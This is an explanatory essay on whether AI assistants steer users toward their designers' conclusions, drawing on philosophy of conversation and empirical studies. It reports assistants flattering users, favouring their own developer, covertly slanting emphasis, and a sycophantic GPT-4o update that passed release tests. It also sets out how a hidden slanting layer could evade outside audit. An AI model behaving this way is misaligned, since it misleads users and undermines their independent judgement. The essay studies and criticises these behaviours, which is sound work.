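# Can an AI system talk with people without steering them toward its designer's conclusions?

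## What does it mean for a dialogue to steer someone?

An AI assistant is a program that answers questions and holds conversations in ordinary language. The best known are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Each runs on a large language model, a system that has learned to produce text from a huge body of existing text. People use assistants to write code and plan holidays, and also to work out what they think about a job offer, a diagnosis or an election. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) reports that OpenAI's and Google's assistants each have over 900 million monthly users, by the companies' own figures, and many of those people ask about politics. In this report, the *designer* is whoever trained the assistant, wrote its instructions or decided how it would earn money, which could be the model's developer, a business that builds a product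 on it, or a sponsor. The worry is that the designer's wishes will shape the user's conclusions.

If a tenant asks an AI assistant whether rent control works, the answer could steer her in at least three ways.

A designer whose business earns its money from landlords can instruct its assistant to argue against rent control. A tenant who asks about rent control, expecting an answer, then gets an argument for the designer's view.

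Or the designer might not care about housing and only want her to come back tomorrow. She mentions that rent control is the only reason she still lives in her neighbourhood, and the system speaks favourably of it. If a landlord had asked, it would have leaned against rent control. Researchers call this *sycophancy*, which means shifting an answer toward what the user believes or wants to hear without evidence that justifies the shift.

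The last way to steer someone is to choose which facts to emphasize or which options to offer, which requires no stated opinion or false sentence. An answer about rent control can dwell on its effects on new construction and say little about the tenants who get to stay in their homes, or do the reverse. Camargo (2026), in *The Invisible Editorial Layer*, gives a similar example about regulation in general: one account stresses consumer protection and accountability, another stresses compliance costs and lost flexibility, and both could pass a fact-check. Psychologists call the strategic use of true statements to mislead "paltering", and *JANUS* (2026) extends that research to language models. The choice of options can also steer someone. Liu (2026), in *Bounded Minds, Generative Machines*, imagines a student who asks for study resources and is offered a free textbook, a reasonably priced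 course and an overpriced "platinum package". The package is a decoy that few students will buy, but it makes the paid course look like the sensible middle option.

### A definition by comparison

*Steering* means moving a user toward a conclusion because it serves the designer's aims, rather than because the evidence supports it. Nobody can read that "because" off a transcript, so the definition needs a comparison behind it. Keep the user, the question and the evidence as they are, change only the designer's aims, and see whether the user ends up with a different view. Write $V(u, q, e, d)$ for the view that user $u$ holds after putting question $q$ to a system with evidence $e$ to draw on and a designer with aims $d$. Steering shows up as

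$$V(u, q, e, d) \neq V(u, q, e, d').$$

The evidence $e$ is everything the system could have drawn on, including what never reached the user, so the definition covers selective omission. A "view" includes how sure the user is. Because a language model's wording is partly random, the comparison has to run over many conversations rather than two transcripts. A difference shows only that at least one of the two designers is steering. To tell which one, you would need to compare them with a designer whose sole aim is that users believe what the evidence supports, and no such designer is available.

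The pure comparison is hard to run because it requires two assistants that differ only in their makers' wishes. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) instead tests the same assistant while varying what its maker stands to gain. In one task, a user who is thinking of investing in an AI company asks how likely the "AI bubble" is to pop within five years, and only the company's name varies. Claude Opus 4.8 gave a lower probability when the company was Anthropic, its own developer, than when it was OpenAI. GPT models showed no such bias, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly biased against Google.

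The company's name would be relevant if the model had read the question as one about that particular company's prospects. So the researchers also had the user pass on a tweet sceptical of language models, with a company tagged at the end, and ask for the chance that *any* company reaches human-level AI using such models. The tag has no bearing on that, but Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 still leaned toward Anthropic. The biases in the paper are often small, and the team tried out most tasks on Claude models first, so the results do not rank the developers. The experiment also measured the models' answers, not their effect on readers' beliefs. Nothing in it shows that anyone at Anthropic asked for the lean. Intent matters when assigning blame, but it makes little difference to the investor who receives the answer.

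### Informing, persuading, manipulating

An assistant can influence people in many ways without steering them. If the tenant changes her mind because the assistant found a study she had never heard of, and any competent designer's assistant would have found it, then the assistant has informed her, because her change of mind did not depend on which of those designers built it.

Persuasion is more difficult to classify. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes rational persuasion as influence with transparent goals, which succeeds only if the evidence survives the listener's scrutiny. If the tenant asks for the strongest case against rent control, the answer is one-sided because she requested it, and the comparison holds her request fixed. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for how its models should behave, gives the example of a user who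 writes that taxes are bad and invites the assistant to change his mind; the approved reply argues for taxes. A campaign group's chatbot that announces its purpose is a harder case. By the comparison it steers the tenant, because another group's chatbot would have left her with a different view, but it does so openly, and she can discount what she reads.

Concealment is central to definitions of manipulation. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) defines it as covertly pursuing an objective that the user has not agreed to and has no reason to suspect. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) adds that manipulation undermines a person's decision-making, often by exploiting weaknesses. An assistant that manipulated people for its designer would be steering them. But much steering would not count as manipulation, at least under the definition in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*,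 which requires someone to subvert honesty or autonomy *deliberately*. For example, an assistant might steer people because its training happened to favour agreeable answers, without anyone intending it.

A system can steer someone toward a conclusion she already held, as in the case of the tenant whose assistant agreed with her. If the designer wants her to get the answer right, the assistant shows her the best evidence against her view, and she might drop it or hold it less firmly. If the designer wants her approval, she leaves at least as sure as she was before. Her final view depends on the designer's aims, even if it is the view she started with.

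Users can get agreement without asking for it. *Confirming Our Biases?* (2026) compared prompts that openly asked a model to support or challenge a claim with prompts that only hinted at the user's side. The hints still shifted the answers, though much more weakly. This weaker effect is more relevant to sycophancy, since a user who asks for support and receives it has got what she requested. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that products optimised for engagement, such as some AI companions, can reinforce harmful beliefs. Betley and colleagues treat sycophancy as a separate failure from a model's own values leaking into its answers, which is sensible if the goal is to repair the training, since the causes differ. For the user, though, both failures lead to a conclusion that depends on what somebody else wanted.

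### How a developer makes an assistant

A designer's aims can enter at several stages, and Timoneda describes those in training. In *pretraining*, the developer has the model predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a large collection of text. The model gains a great deal of knowledge this way but is not yet an assistant. Given "What is the capital of France?", it may well continue with "What is the capital of Germany?", because lists of questions are common in text.

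Developers use *instruction tuning* to teach a model to answer prompts. They train it on prompts paired with good responses, and it then also answers questions outside the training set. Around 13,000 pairs have been enough for this, and in one case 1,000 were.

The next stage is *preference training*, whose best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The model writes several answers to the same prompt, typically between four and nine, and people rank them from best to worst. The developer uses the rankings to train a second model, the *reward model*, to score answers the way the raters would, and then adjusts the assistant so that its answers score highly. The reward model for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model of this kind, had a training set of 33,000 prompts. The raters' guidelines contain many judgment calls about which questions have a right answer and whose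 views deserve a hearing, and raters also tend to like answers that agree with their own views. Some developers publish their intentions. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), for example, states that it plays a crucial role in training Claude and directly shapes its behaviour.

After training, a business can still shape a model's answers through a *system prompt*, which is text that the model receives before the conversation starts and that the user usually never sees. In one example in OpenAI's *Model Spec*, a business instructs the assistant to answer as an opponent of affirmative action. When a user asks whether it believes in affirmative action, the approved answer is "No", with a reason. OpenAI acknowledges that this user may not know about the instruction. On the definition used here, the assistant is steering the user. The *Model Spec* also forbids the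 assistant to "steer the user in pursuit of an agenda of its own", and counts selective emphasis, omission and refusal to engage as possible forms of steering. The two rules are consistent because the ban covers the *assistant's* agenda and leaves businesses broad latitude to supply theirs, short of some kinds of deception. OpenAI holds ChatGPT itself to a stricter standard, under which outside parties may not introduce biases that undermine users' ability to form informed opinions.

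The product around the model also affects what the user reads. A search tool selects the documents that the model draws on, memory carries over what the user revealed in earlier conversations, filters block or alter answers, and an advertiser may be paying for some of the product. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that users interact with more than the model. It commits the company to optimising responses for the user's benefit, not for revenue or for time on site that doesn't benefit the user, and concedes that the company's models do not yet fully follow the Spec. Camargo describes how a company might break such a commitment. A hidden layer could raise the odds that the model mentions a sponsor's product, or puts a word like "reliable" next to its name, without showing the user anything that resembles an advertisement. He presents this as a possibility,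 with made-up numbers, and does not claim to have caught a company doing it.

He also proves a small result about why outsiders struggle to trace a slant to its source. Let $P(w \mid x)$ be the probability that the untouched model gives to the next word $w$ after the text $x$, and let $Q(w \mid x)$ be the slanted probabilities that somebody would prefer. Add

$$\log \frac{Q(w \mid x)}{P(w \mid x)}$$

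to the model's raw score for each word, and the output follows $Q$ exactly, provided $P$ gave at least some chance to every word that $Q$ does. So a balanced model with a slanted layer on top can produce the same text, word for word and with the same frequencies, as a slanted model with nothing on top. No number of conversations will tell them apart. Anyone without inside access has to judge the assistant as people meet it.

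### Three tests

Steering is defined by comparing an assistant with a version of it built around different designer aims. Outsiders cannot get that other version, but they can get three rougher substitutes.

The *designer swap* is a test of whether another designer's system would say the same thing given the same evidence. The evidence has to be the same because one system may know less than another. Timoneda ran 7,500 scripted conversations with models from six developers. On abortion, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 took positions and shifted them toward each user's view, Google's Gemma 4 declined to take a side with anyone, and xAI's Grok 4.3 accommodated only conservatives. On climate change and Nazism, five of the six kept the same position with every user. Agreement between systems is weaker evidence against steering than it may seem, because designers can share an incentive. For example, all six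 models sided with the user on pineapple on pizza.

This is why we need the *user swap*, which checks whether the substance of an answer stays the same when the user's stated opinion or identity changes. Timoneda's scripted users differed only in a randomly assigned political identity, which they revealed in small talk. Refusing to answer counts as part of the substance here. Claude Opus 4.8 took a position on abortion for strongly conservative users 35 percent of the time and almost never for anyone else. Averages can hide such differences. On a scale from 0 to 10, three systems can all average 5: one that always refuses (scored at the midpoint), one that gives everybody a balanced answer, and one that gives liberals a pro-choice answer and conservatives a pro-life one. Tone and examples may reasonably vary with the user, and the answer should change if the tenant brings real evidence. OpenAI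 has a similar rule, that the factual parts of an answer to an objective question should not depend on how the user phrases the question. But a system that gives every user its designer's view would also fully pass the user swap.

A system could avoid steering people by telling them nothing, so we also need a *correction test*. A system passes if a user who is wrong can find that out. Suppose a tenant wrongly believes that her city's rent rules cover new buildings. The conversation should give her a way to discover the mistake, even if she never asks and would rather not know. Two remedies that developers and regulators propose are relevant here. *Calibration* means that a system's stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that claims made with 70% confidence are true about 70% of the time. This would help her judge how much to rely on an answer. *Disclosure* means telling users or outsiders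 that they are dealing with an AI system, what slant it has, who pays for it or how its designer instructed it.

The correction test works only where somebody knows the right answer. "Does rent control work?" mixes questions of fact, such as what happens to rents and construction, with the question of who should bear the cost, which has no authoritative answer. The tenant may also be wrong about the assistant. Timoneda points out that unequal treatment of users exists only across conversations, so she can't see from her own chat that a landlord got a different answer.

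## How can a conversation between people get past the questioner's biases?

A tenant who asks a friend "Why does rent control work?" is assuming that it does. Her friend can ask her whether that's true. They may also know different things, he about repairs from once renting out a flat, and she about eviction. Two people sometimes end a conversation like this with a view that neither held at the start or planned to reach. This is close to the opposite of steering, so human conversation is a natural standard for an AI assistant.

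In *talking to & from smart machines*, a message to the Humanist email discussion group he edits, Willard McCarty (2024) described reading a friend's long exchange with a large language model. The model's agility amazed him at first, but the longer he read, the more it reminded him of an eager student or a very able ping-pong opponent. He asked the group what it would take for a model to hold a "genuine conversation", in which the user had less control and the model was less eager to please. His impression came from one transcript, and the models of early 2024 are now old, but his question doesn't depend on that impression.

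### Letting the subject lead

McCarty took the phrase from the German philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer. In *Truth and Method*, Gadamer (1960) used conversation as a model to explain how people understand texts. He observed that people talk of "conducting" a conversation, but the more genuine it is, the less either partner's will directs it, and nobody knows in advance what will come out of it.

Instead, the subject matter determines where the conversation goes. If the tenant says that rent control keeps neighbourhoods together, her friend considers whether it does. If he remarks that she would say that, given her lease, he is explaining her opinion rather than weighing it, and they are no longer discussing rent control. Gadamer does not count therapy or police interrogation as conversation, because in both, one person is studying the other.

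Both partners arrive with what Gadamer calls prejudices, which are judgements made before examining all the evidence and may turn out to be right. Gadamer thinks nobody can understand anything without them, so he asks people to become aware of their prejudices rather than to be neutral. The hidden ones are harmful, and someone who believes he has none will struggle to find them. People usually notice a prejudice when they encounter something that makes no sense on their assumptions, such as a puzzling remark. They can then put the old opinion "at risk" by treating it as a possibility that the conversation might overturn.

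For Gadamer, being open to another person means accepting some things that count against me even though nobody forces me to. It does not mean doing whatever the other person wants, which he calls slavish. He also mentions the servant who tyrannises his master by serving him. He criticises people who study others only to predict them, and those who claim to understand someone better than she understands herself, a habit he finds in teaching and charitable work. Gadamer was writing about people, but a company that models what will bring a user back tomorrow is also studying her in order to predict her, and an assistant that agrees with everything resembles the servant.

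Gadamer would call the tenant's badly worded question "slanted", because a real question lies behind it but the wording points somewhere else. A good partner looks for the real question, and looks for whatever strength the other person's opinion has before looking for its weaknesses.

This describes what a good conversation is like for the people in it, but doesn't establish that they end up nearer the truth. Two friends who follow the subject wherever it goes can reach the same wrong conclusion. Gadamer also says no one can teach the art of questioning as a craft, because it belongs to people who already want to know. If he is right, no designer can write it into a system prompt. A designer who knew what conditions make such conversation useful might still be able to arrange some of them.

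### Opponents who mean it

In *Of the Liberty of Thought and Discussion*, the second chapter of *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill gave a reason to expect disagreement to help. He observed that everyone admits to being fallible, but few people take precautions against it. Absolute princes, who are used to unlimited deference, are completely confident in their opinions on nearly every subject. People who sometimes hear their opinions disputed have that confidence only in the opinions that everyone around them shares. An assistant that defers to its users can put anyone in the prince's position.

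Mill's remedy is for a student to hear opposing arguments from people who believe them, in their "most plausible and persuasive form". Hearing them from her own teacher, with refutations attached, is not enough. If she doesn't know the other side's reasons, she has no ground for preferring either opinion.

Mill thought the speaker should believe the argument because believers do their utmost for their case. If that is why belief matters, an assistant that made an equally strong case without believing it might do as well. A rough check would be to show committed opponents of rent control the assistant's version of their argument and ask whether they would be content to use it.

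The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas approached the problem through the rules of argument. Monti (2026) explains in *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models* that Habermas thought a speaker makes several claims at once: that what she says is true, that it is right by the norms she shares with her listener, and that she is sincere. The listener can challenge any of them. People who talk this way are trying to reach an understanding. Steering is instead an example of what Habermas calls *strategic* action, in which the speaker has already fixed the goal and chooses words to achieve it.

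Habermas's conditions for a fair argument follow from the contrast. Anyone able to contribute may take part, anyone may question any claim, no participant controls the course of the discussion, and nobody applies any pressure except that of a better argument. Real arguments never fully meet these conditions, and the American philosopher Richard Rorty disputed Habermas's claim that such rules are universally valid. The conditions are still useful for examining an agreement, because they prompt one to ask who was in no position to object.

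### Socrates and the slave boy

Socratic questioning is supposed to let a person reach a conclusion on their own. The most famous demonstration is in Plato's *Meno*. Socrates wants to show Meno that one of Meno's slaves, a boy who has never studied geometry, can solve a problem just by answering questions. He draws a square with sides of two feet and an area of four square feet, and asks how long the sides of a square with twice the area would be. The boy says four feet, but that square has an area of sixteen. He tries three feet, which gives nine, and then admits he doesn't know.

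Socrates tells Meno that this perplexity has done the boy good, because he would never have looked for something he thought he already knew. In the translation on Perseids, a site that hosts classical texts, he says that from here on he will "merely ask questions", and he invites Meno to catch him teaching. He puts four of the original squares together to make the sixteen-foot square. Then he draws a diagonal across each of the four, so that the diagonals form a tilted square in the middle. Each diagonal cuts a four-foot square in half, and the tilted square contains four of the halves:

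$$4 \times \tfrac{1}{2} \times 4 = 8.$$

The boy agrees that the side they were looking for is the diagonal.

Meno could have objected on several grounds. The boy thought of the two wrong answers himself, but Socrates introduced the diagonal, and after that the boy mostly says yes. Gadamer, though he admired Plato, says that a teacher's question is "a question without a questioner", and Socrates already knew the answer to this one. The boy was also a slave answering in front of his master, which put him in a poor position to argue. The scene is also fiction, so Plato wrote the boy's answers as well as Socrates' questions. He probably wrote them in about 385 BC, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato: Meno*.

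Even so, Socrates leads the boy without steering him, because the boy's conclusion depends on the figure and not on what the questioner wants. If another questioner had asked equally leading questions to get him to settle on three feet, the boy could still have counted the squares and got nine instead of the eight he needed.

With rent control, the tenant has no such way to check the answer. "You'd agree that people should be able to stay in their homes?" leads toward supporting it, and "You'd agree that a city needs more homes?" leads toward opposing it. The tenant could say yes at every step of either sequence and have nothing to count at the end to test the conclusion. Leading questions are safe only to the extent that the person answering can check the steps for herself. Socrates seems to have seen part of this, since he compares the boy's new opinions to a dream and says that they will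 become knowledge only if people question him again, many times and in different ways.

### What a group catches

Psychologists have measured how much discussion helps people with a problem that has a definite answer. In Peter Wason's selection task, four cards show A, K, 4 and 7. Each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Participants must say which cards they need to turn over to test the rule that any card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Most people pick only the A, or the A and the 4. The correct answer is the A and the 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, while nothing behind the 4 could.

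David Moshman and Molly Geil gave college students a version of this task in *Collaborative Reasoning* (1998). Three of the 32 students who worked alone solved it (9 percent), compared with 15 of the 20 groups of five or six (75 percent).

Perhaps each successful group just happened to contain someone who knew the answer. If 3 in 32 people can solve the task alone, the chance that a group of $n$ people includes at least one of them is

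$$1 - \left(\tfrac{29}{32}\right)^{n},$$

which is 39 percent for five people and 45 percent for six. That falls well short of 75 percent. The solo sample is small, so the true solo rate could be higher, but it would have to be about 22 percent to explain the result, and abstract versions of the task usually produce something nearer 10. Moshman and Geil concluded that the groups had reasoned together, building better arguments than most individuals produced, and that copying and peer pressure did not explain their success.

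In *Why Do Humans Reason?* (2011), Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argue that reasoning evolved for arguing with other people, both to persuade them and to judge their arguments. People are therefore lazy and one-sided when they produce reasons for their own view, and much more demanding when they evaluate someone else's. A person thinking alone has nobody to scrutinize her reasons in this way. In a group that disagrees, bias becomes almost useful, because each member builds the case for her own side and the others point out its flaws.

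In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (2016), Trouche, Johansson and colleagues tested whether people judge other people's arguments more critically than their own. Participants wrote arguments for their answers to reasoning problems and later judged other people's arguments, one of which was actually their own. Among those who didn't notice, more than half rejected their own argument, and they were more likely to reject it when their answer had been wrong. The evolutionary explanation is much harder to test, but the case for discussion doesn't depend on it.

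The card task makes discussion look more effective than it might on other questions, because once somebody explains why the 7 must be turned over, the others can see that she is right. People can't check an answer about who should bear the cost of housing in the same way.

### When talk makes people worse

Without disagreement, discussion can push people further in the direction they already leaned. In *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007), Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie had residents of Boulder, a liberal city in Colorado, and Colorado Springs, a conservative one, discuss climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions in small groups with others from their own city. Participants recorded their opinions anonymously before and after. The Boulder groups became more liberal and the Colorado Springs groups more conservative, and opinions within the groups became more alike.

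Psychologists call this *group polarisation*. Part of the usual explanation is that people want the others in the group to think well of them. Another part is that a like-minded group produces arguments mostly for the side it already favours, so even a careful listener hears mostly one side. A tenant alone with an assistant that keeps supplying reasons for her view also hears mostly one side.

People often steer each other too, sometimes with a single word. In *Reconstruction of Automobile Destruction* (1974), Loftus and Palmer showed students a film of a car accident, then asked some how fast the cars were going when they "hit" each other and others how fast they were going when they "smashed into" each other. A week later, 16 of the 50 students who had heard "smashed" remembered broken glass that wasn't in the film, compared with 7 of the 50 who had heard "hit".

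Financial incentives make the problem worse. For *The Market for Financial Advice* (2012), Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar sent trained testers to financial advisers, posing as clients with different portfolios and misconceptions. The advisers often reinforced a client's mistake when it suited their own interests. They also pushed funds with higher fees on clients who already had well-diversified, low-fee portfolios. So "as good as talking to a person" is an ambiguous standard for an AI system, because the person could be a thoughtful friend or a salesman.

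### Which conditions could a machine meet?

Good conversations seem to work because the partners have independent information, are willing to disagree and are open to being changed, and because neither controls where the conversation ends up. An AI system is much more likely to meet some of these conditions than others.

A language model was trained on far more text about rent control than the tenant's friend has read, so providing information seems easy. Providing an independent view is harder. If her friend formed his opinion by asking the same assistant, the two of them are comparing opinions from the same source. A million people who rely on one adviser can all make the same mistake, rather than the different mistakes they would make by relying on different friends.

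A model can also disagree, at least on request. Whether it does so unprompted depends on its training. In *Alone Together*, the philosopher Ondřej Beran (2026) describes trying to get ChatGPT to recommend songs with a mood he calls "melancholic euphoria". He missed the friction and productive conflict he gets from friends, who would have made fun of his rambling or pressed him to be clearer. He also could not get ChatGPT to assess the Pinochet dictatorship in Chile without listing its pros as well as its cons, a response that neither flatters nor disagrees.

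A model that drops its answer because the user objected may look open, but it is open in Gadamer's sense only if the objection contained a reason. The risk is also one-sided, since a chat may change the user's mind but ordinarily leaves the developer's stored model unchanged. Monti adds that a model can correct a mistake during a conversation but cannot revise its developer's rules. For example, he says a chatbot can neither contest nor revise a ban on certain words. He overstates this a little, because a model can write a critique of its own rules, even though the critique has no effect on them.

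Control is the hardest condition to meet, because the party that holds it is not in the conversation. The tenant can argue about rent control with the assistant, but not with whoever wrote the system prompt.

Some philosophers would say that a machine could meet all these conditions and still not be a conversation partner. Monti objects that it lacks a *lifeworld*, Habermas's term for the shared world of experience and social relations that speakers draw on. A chatbot has no experience to check a claim against, no standing as a peer and, in Monti's view, no inner states that a claim to be sincere could match. If it convinces a user of something, the two have not reached that conviction together. He thinks that having a model show the sources behind its answers would help, but would not make the exchange reciprocal.

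Beran's objection concerns trust and what is at stake. A friend who urges you to explain yourself can be disappointed in you, and you can be annoyed with him. Beran compares telling a chatbot to produce the same words to buying several copies of a newspaper to confirm its report, an image he borrows from Wittgenstein. He limits his point to our present concepts and attitudes and makes no claim about chatbots' minds.

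Tradition is the third thing machines are said to lack. Razeghi (2026), in *Human–AI Co-Interpretation for Responsible AI*, reserves understanding for people who belong to a history and answer for their interpretations, and treats a model's output as a candidate reading that a person must still judge. Lockwood (2026), in *Equity Bias*, uses Gadamer to argue nearly the reverse, that AI systems are interpreters with their own prejudgements, which reflect whose knowledge went into them. The two views are partly compatible, because a system can inherit prejudgements from its training text without being able to put them at risk of revision.

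Whether an AI system understands may matter little to a tenant who only wants to stop being wrong. Razeghi sets that question aside and asks how to organise the exchange, for instance by having the system show rival readings side by side with their sources. Gadamer offers a stronger reply, because he counts reading as a kind of conversation. A text can't speak except through its reader, and its author may be unknown, yet reading it can still show people that their expectations were wrong. In a 1972 essay that Vessey and Blauwkamp (2006) translated as "The Incapacity for Conversation", he also argued that calling someone incapable of dialogue is merely an excuse for not listening. He meant people, so this doesn't settle the matter for machines. But the students with the cards could be corrected by any argument they were able to check, and a sound argument about the 7 is just as sound when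 a machine produces it. If the tenant is wrong about which buildings her city's rent rules cover, an assistant can correct her, whether or not it has a world, by pointing her to the text of the rules.

The reply is weaker when the evidence is a conversation partner's own experience. A friend who has been evicted can say what it was like, and the questioner can ask him more about it. An AI assistant can only pass on what others have written.

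A book also has an advantage over a sycophantic assistant, because it gives the landlord and the tenant the same words and the assistant does not. If Mercier and Sperber are right that other people's arguments help us because they come from the other side, an assistant that takes the tenant's side leaves her worse off. It gives her more reasons for what she already thinks, and nobody challenges them.

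## Why do AI systems tend to agree with the person asking?

A developer can unintentionally train an assistant to agree with users. If the people who rank answers in preference training favour those that agree with the user, the reward model gives such answers higher scores, and the assistant learns to give them.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for evidence of this in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They analyzed about 15,000 pairs of answers from data Anthropic had published, checking which features of an answer predicted that a person would choose it over the other. Agreement with the user's views was among the strongest predictors. Both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written answer that endorsed a user's mistake over a correct one. When the researchers selected answers with high reward-model scores, those answers were sometimes more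 sycophantic and less truthful. One of Anthropic's models was sycophantic even before reinforcement learning, so earlier stages of training probably contribute too. The models in the study are long obsolete, but researchers still explain sycophancy mainly this way.

The raters' preference can be weak. Suppose they see an agreeable answer next to an equally good neutral one, and pick the agreeable one 55 percent of the time. Reward models usually turn such choices into scores $r$ with the rule

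$$P(\text{agreeable wins}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_{\text{agreeable}} - r_{\text{neutral}})}},$$

which makes the gap between the two scores about 0.2. The developer then trains the assistant to score as highly as possible, minus a penalty for drifting away from the model it started as. If $\beta$ is the strength of that penalty, ideal training multiplies the odds of the agreeable answer by $e^{0.2/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.1$ the odds rise about 7.4 times, so a model that began by agreeing in half its answers ends up agreeing in 88 percent of them. These numbers are invented, and real training rewards other things and stops short of the ideal. But a preference that no rater would notice in herself can become the assistant's usual behaviour.

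### The update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind most ChatGPT conversations, and began withdrawing it three days after the rollout was complete. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI had added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company believes that this change and several others together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), it had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

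This is a developer's early assessment of its own failure, and OpenAI did not publish an experiment that isolates the effect of the thumbs data from that of the other changes. Still, the account is unusually detailed about how the model passed its tests. The automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response than to the testers' concerns, and later described this as a mistake.

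OpenAI therefore relied on user approval twice, first as a reward in training and then as a reason to release the model. User trials could hardly expose a model that pleased its users too much, because such a model would do well in them. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to block a launch over bad behaviour even when user trials look good.

OpenAI also said that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations made sycophancy worse in some cases, although it had no evidence that memory did so broadly. A model that knows more about a user has more to agree with. Kelley and Riedl (2026) tested nine models in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*. They found that personal details made the models more emotionally aligned with the user, while the effect on the models' independence of judgement depended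 on the role the models were playing.

### Approval and engagement

There is much less evidence for a stronger claim critics often make, that companies train assistants to keep people coming back. OpenAI confirms that it trains for approval. When it sets reward signals, it considers whether users like the answers, along with correctness, helpfulness and safety. It lists "usage patterns" separately, among the measurements it takes when it tests a nearly finished model on a small number of users. These measurements aren't a training reward, but they could have a similar effect, because a company that compares two candidate models and releases the one people use more is selecting for engagement. OpenAI doesn't say whether usage influenced the GPT-4o decision.

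Developers' incentives may also contribute to this tendency. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that participants who had talked to a sycophantic model were about 13 percent more willing to use it again than participants who had talked to a critical one. They argue that developers therefore have little reason to fix the problem, and that optimising for satisfaction has probably already made models more sycophantic. This is plausible, but the experiment measured users' willingness to return, not what companies reward in training. Companies also have some reason to limit flattery, since OpenAI withdrew an update within days when its flattery became embarrassing.

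### Misled by true examples

An assistant can make someone too confident without flattering her or telling her anything false, just by picking examples that fit what she has already said. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) worked out how such examples affect a perfectly rational user, who weighs all the evidence correctly and has no desire to be proved right.

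In their model, the user has several hypotheses about how something works and tells a chatbot one of them. An unbiased chatbot ignores her hypothesis and gives her an example drawn from the world as it is. With enough such examples, she will find the truth if it is among her hypotheses. A sycophantic chatbot gives her an example drawn from the world as it would be if the hypothesis she stated were true. She doesn't know this, so she treats the example as a fair sample.

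To see the effect in numbers, imagine two possible rules for sets of three numbers. Rule A allows only 10 triples. Rule B allows 100, including those 10. The user thinks the two rules are equally likely and proposes A, and the chatbot shows her a triple that fits A. She reasons that a random draw would produce this particular triple one time in 10 under A and one time in 100 under B, so by Bayes' rule

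$$P(A \mid \text{triple}) = \frac{0.5 \times \frac{1}{10}}{0.5 \times \frac{1}{10} + 0.5 \times \frac{1}{100}} = \frac{10}{11} \approx 91\%.$$

A second triple that fits A raises her confidence in A to 99 percent. If the true rule is B, a random triple would have refuted A nine times out of ten.

If there are many users like her, and half propose A and half propose B, everyone who proposes A becomes 91 percent sure of it. Of those who propose B, nine in ten see a triple that A forbids and drop A, while one in ten see a triple that A also allows and become 91 percent sure of A. So 55 percent of all the users are 91 percent sure of A, and the other 45 percent are certain it is false. Their average belief in A is $0.55 \times \frac{10}{11}$, or 50 percent, the same as at the start, and this calculation doesn't depend on which rule is true.

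Batista and Griffiths prove that this holds in general. If $d_0$ is what the user knew beforehand and $d_1$ is the chatbot's example, then for any hypothesis $h$

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,p(h \mid d_0, d_1)\,\right] = p(h \mid d_0).$$

Across the whole group, the chatbot's examples appear exactly as often as the users' own beliefs would predict, so they can't change the group's average belief. But each user keeps getting examples that fit her own guess and becomes more confident in it. As a result, nearly everyone feels that she has learned something, even though the group as a whole has learned nothing.

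The proof assumes that users propose each hypothesis as often as their confidence in it implies. If they always propose their favourite instead, the average shifts toward whatever was already popular. For example, a group that is 60 percent sure of A and always proposes it will be 94 percent sure after one example. The harm also depends on the user not knowing that the chatbot chose its triples to fit A. If she knew, she would expect such a triple under either rule and would learn nothing from it.

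United Nations University's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket* describes a separate model in which an ideal Bayesian user can also spiral into a false belief. The chatbot agrees with the user's hunch, the user returns with a bolder version, and the chatbot agrees with that too.

If a tenant says that rent control keeps neighbourhoods together, an assistant might tell her about three cities where it did. All three examples could be true, but they don't test her view if the assistant looked only for cities that supported it.

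### Guessing the rule behind 2-4-6

Batista and Griffiths tested their prediction on 557 people with a puzzle that Peter Wason published in 1960. Participants see the numbers 2-4-6 and try to guess the rule that produced them. In this version, the rule was that all three numbers must be even. Most people guess a narrower rule, such as "increases by 2", which 8-10-12 would seem to confirm.

Each participant played three rounds with a chatbot that ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.1. In every round they saw a triple, stated their guess and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be correct. The first triple was always 2-4-6, and the later ones depended on which of five versions of the chatbot the participant had.

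| Version of the chatbot | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Showed random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| Chose triples that broke the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| Had instructions to be enthusiastic and validating, but none about triples | 11.8% | shown only in a graph |
| Chose triples that fitted the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| Default GPT-5.1, with no instructions about how to choose triples | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

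The most important comparison is between the first and last rows. People who saw random examples found the rule five times as often as people who used the ordinary chatbot. They also lost most of their confidence, which was usually appropriate because most of their first guesses were wrong. People who used the ordinary chatbot became slightly more confident in guesses that were nearly always wrong.

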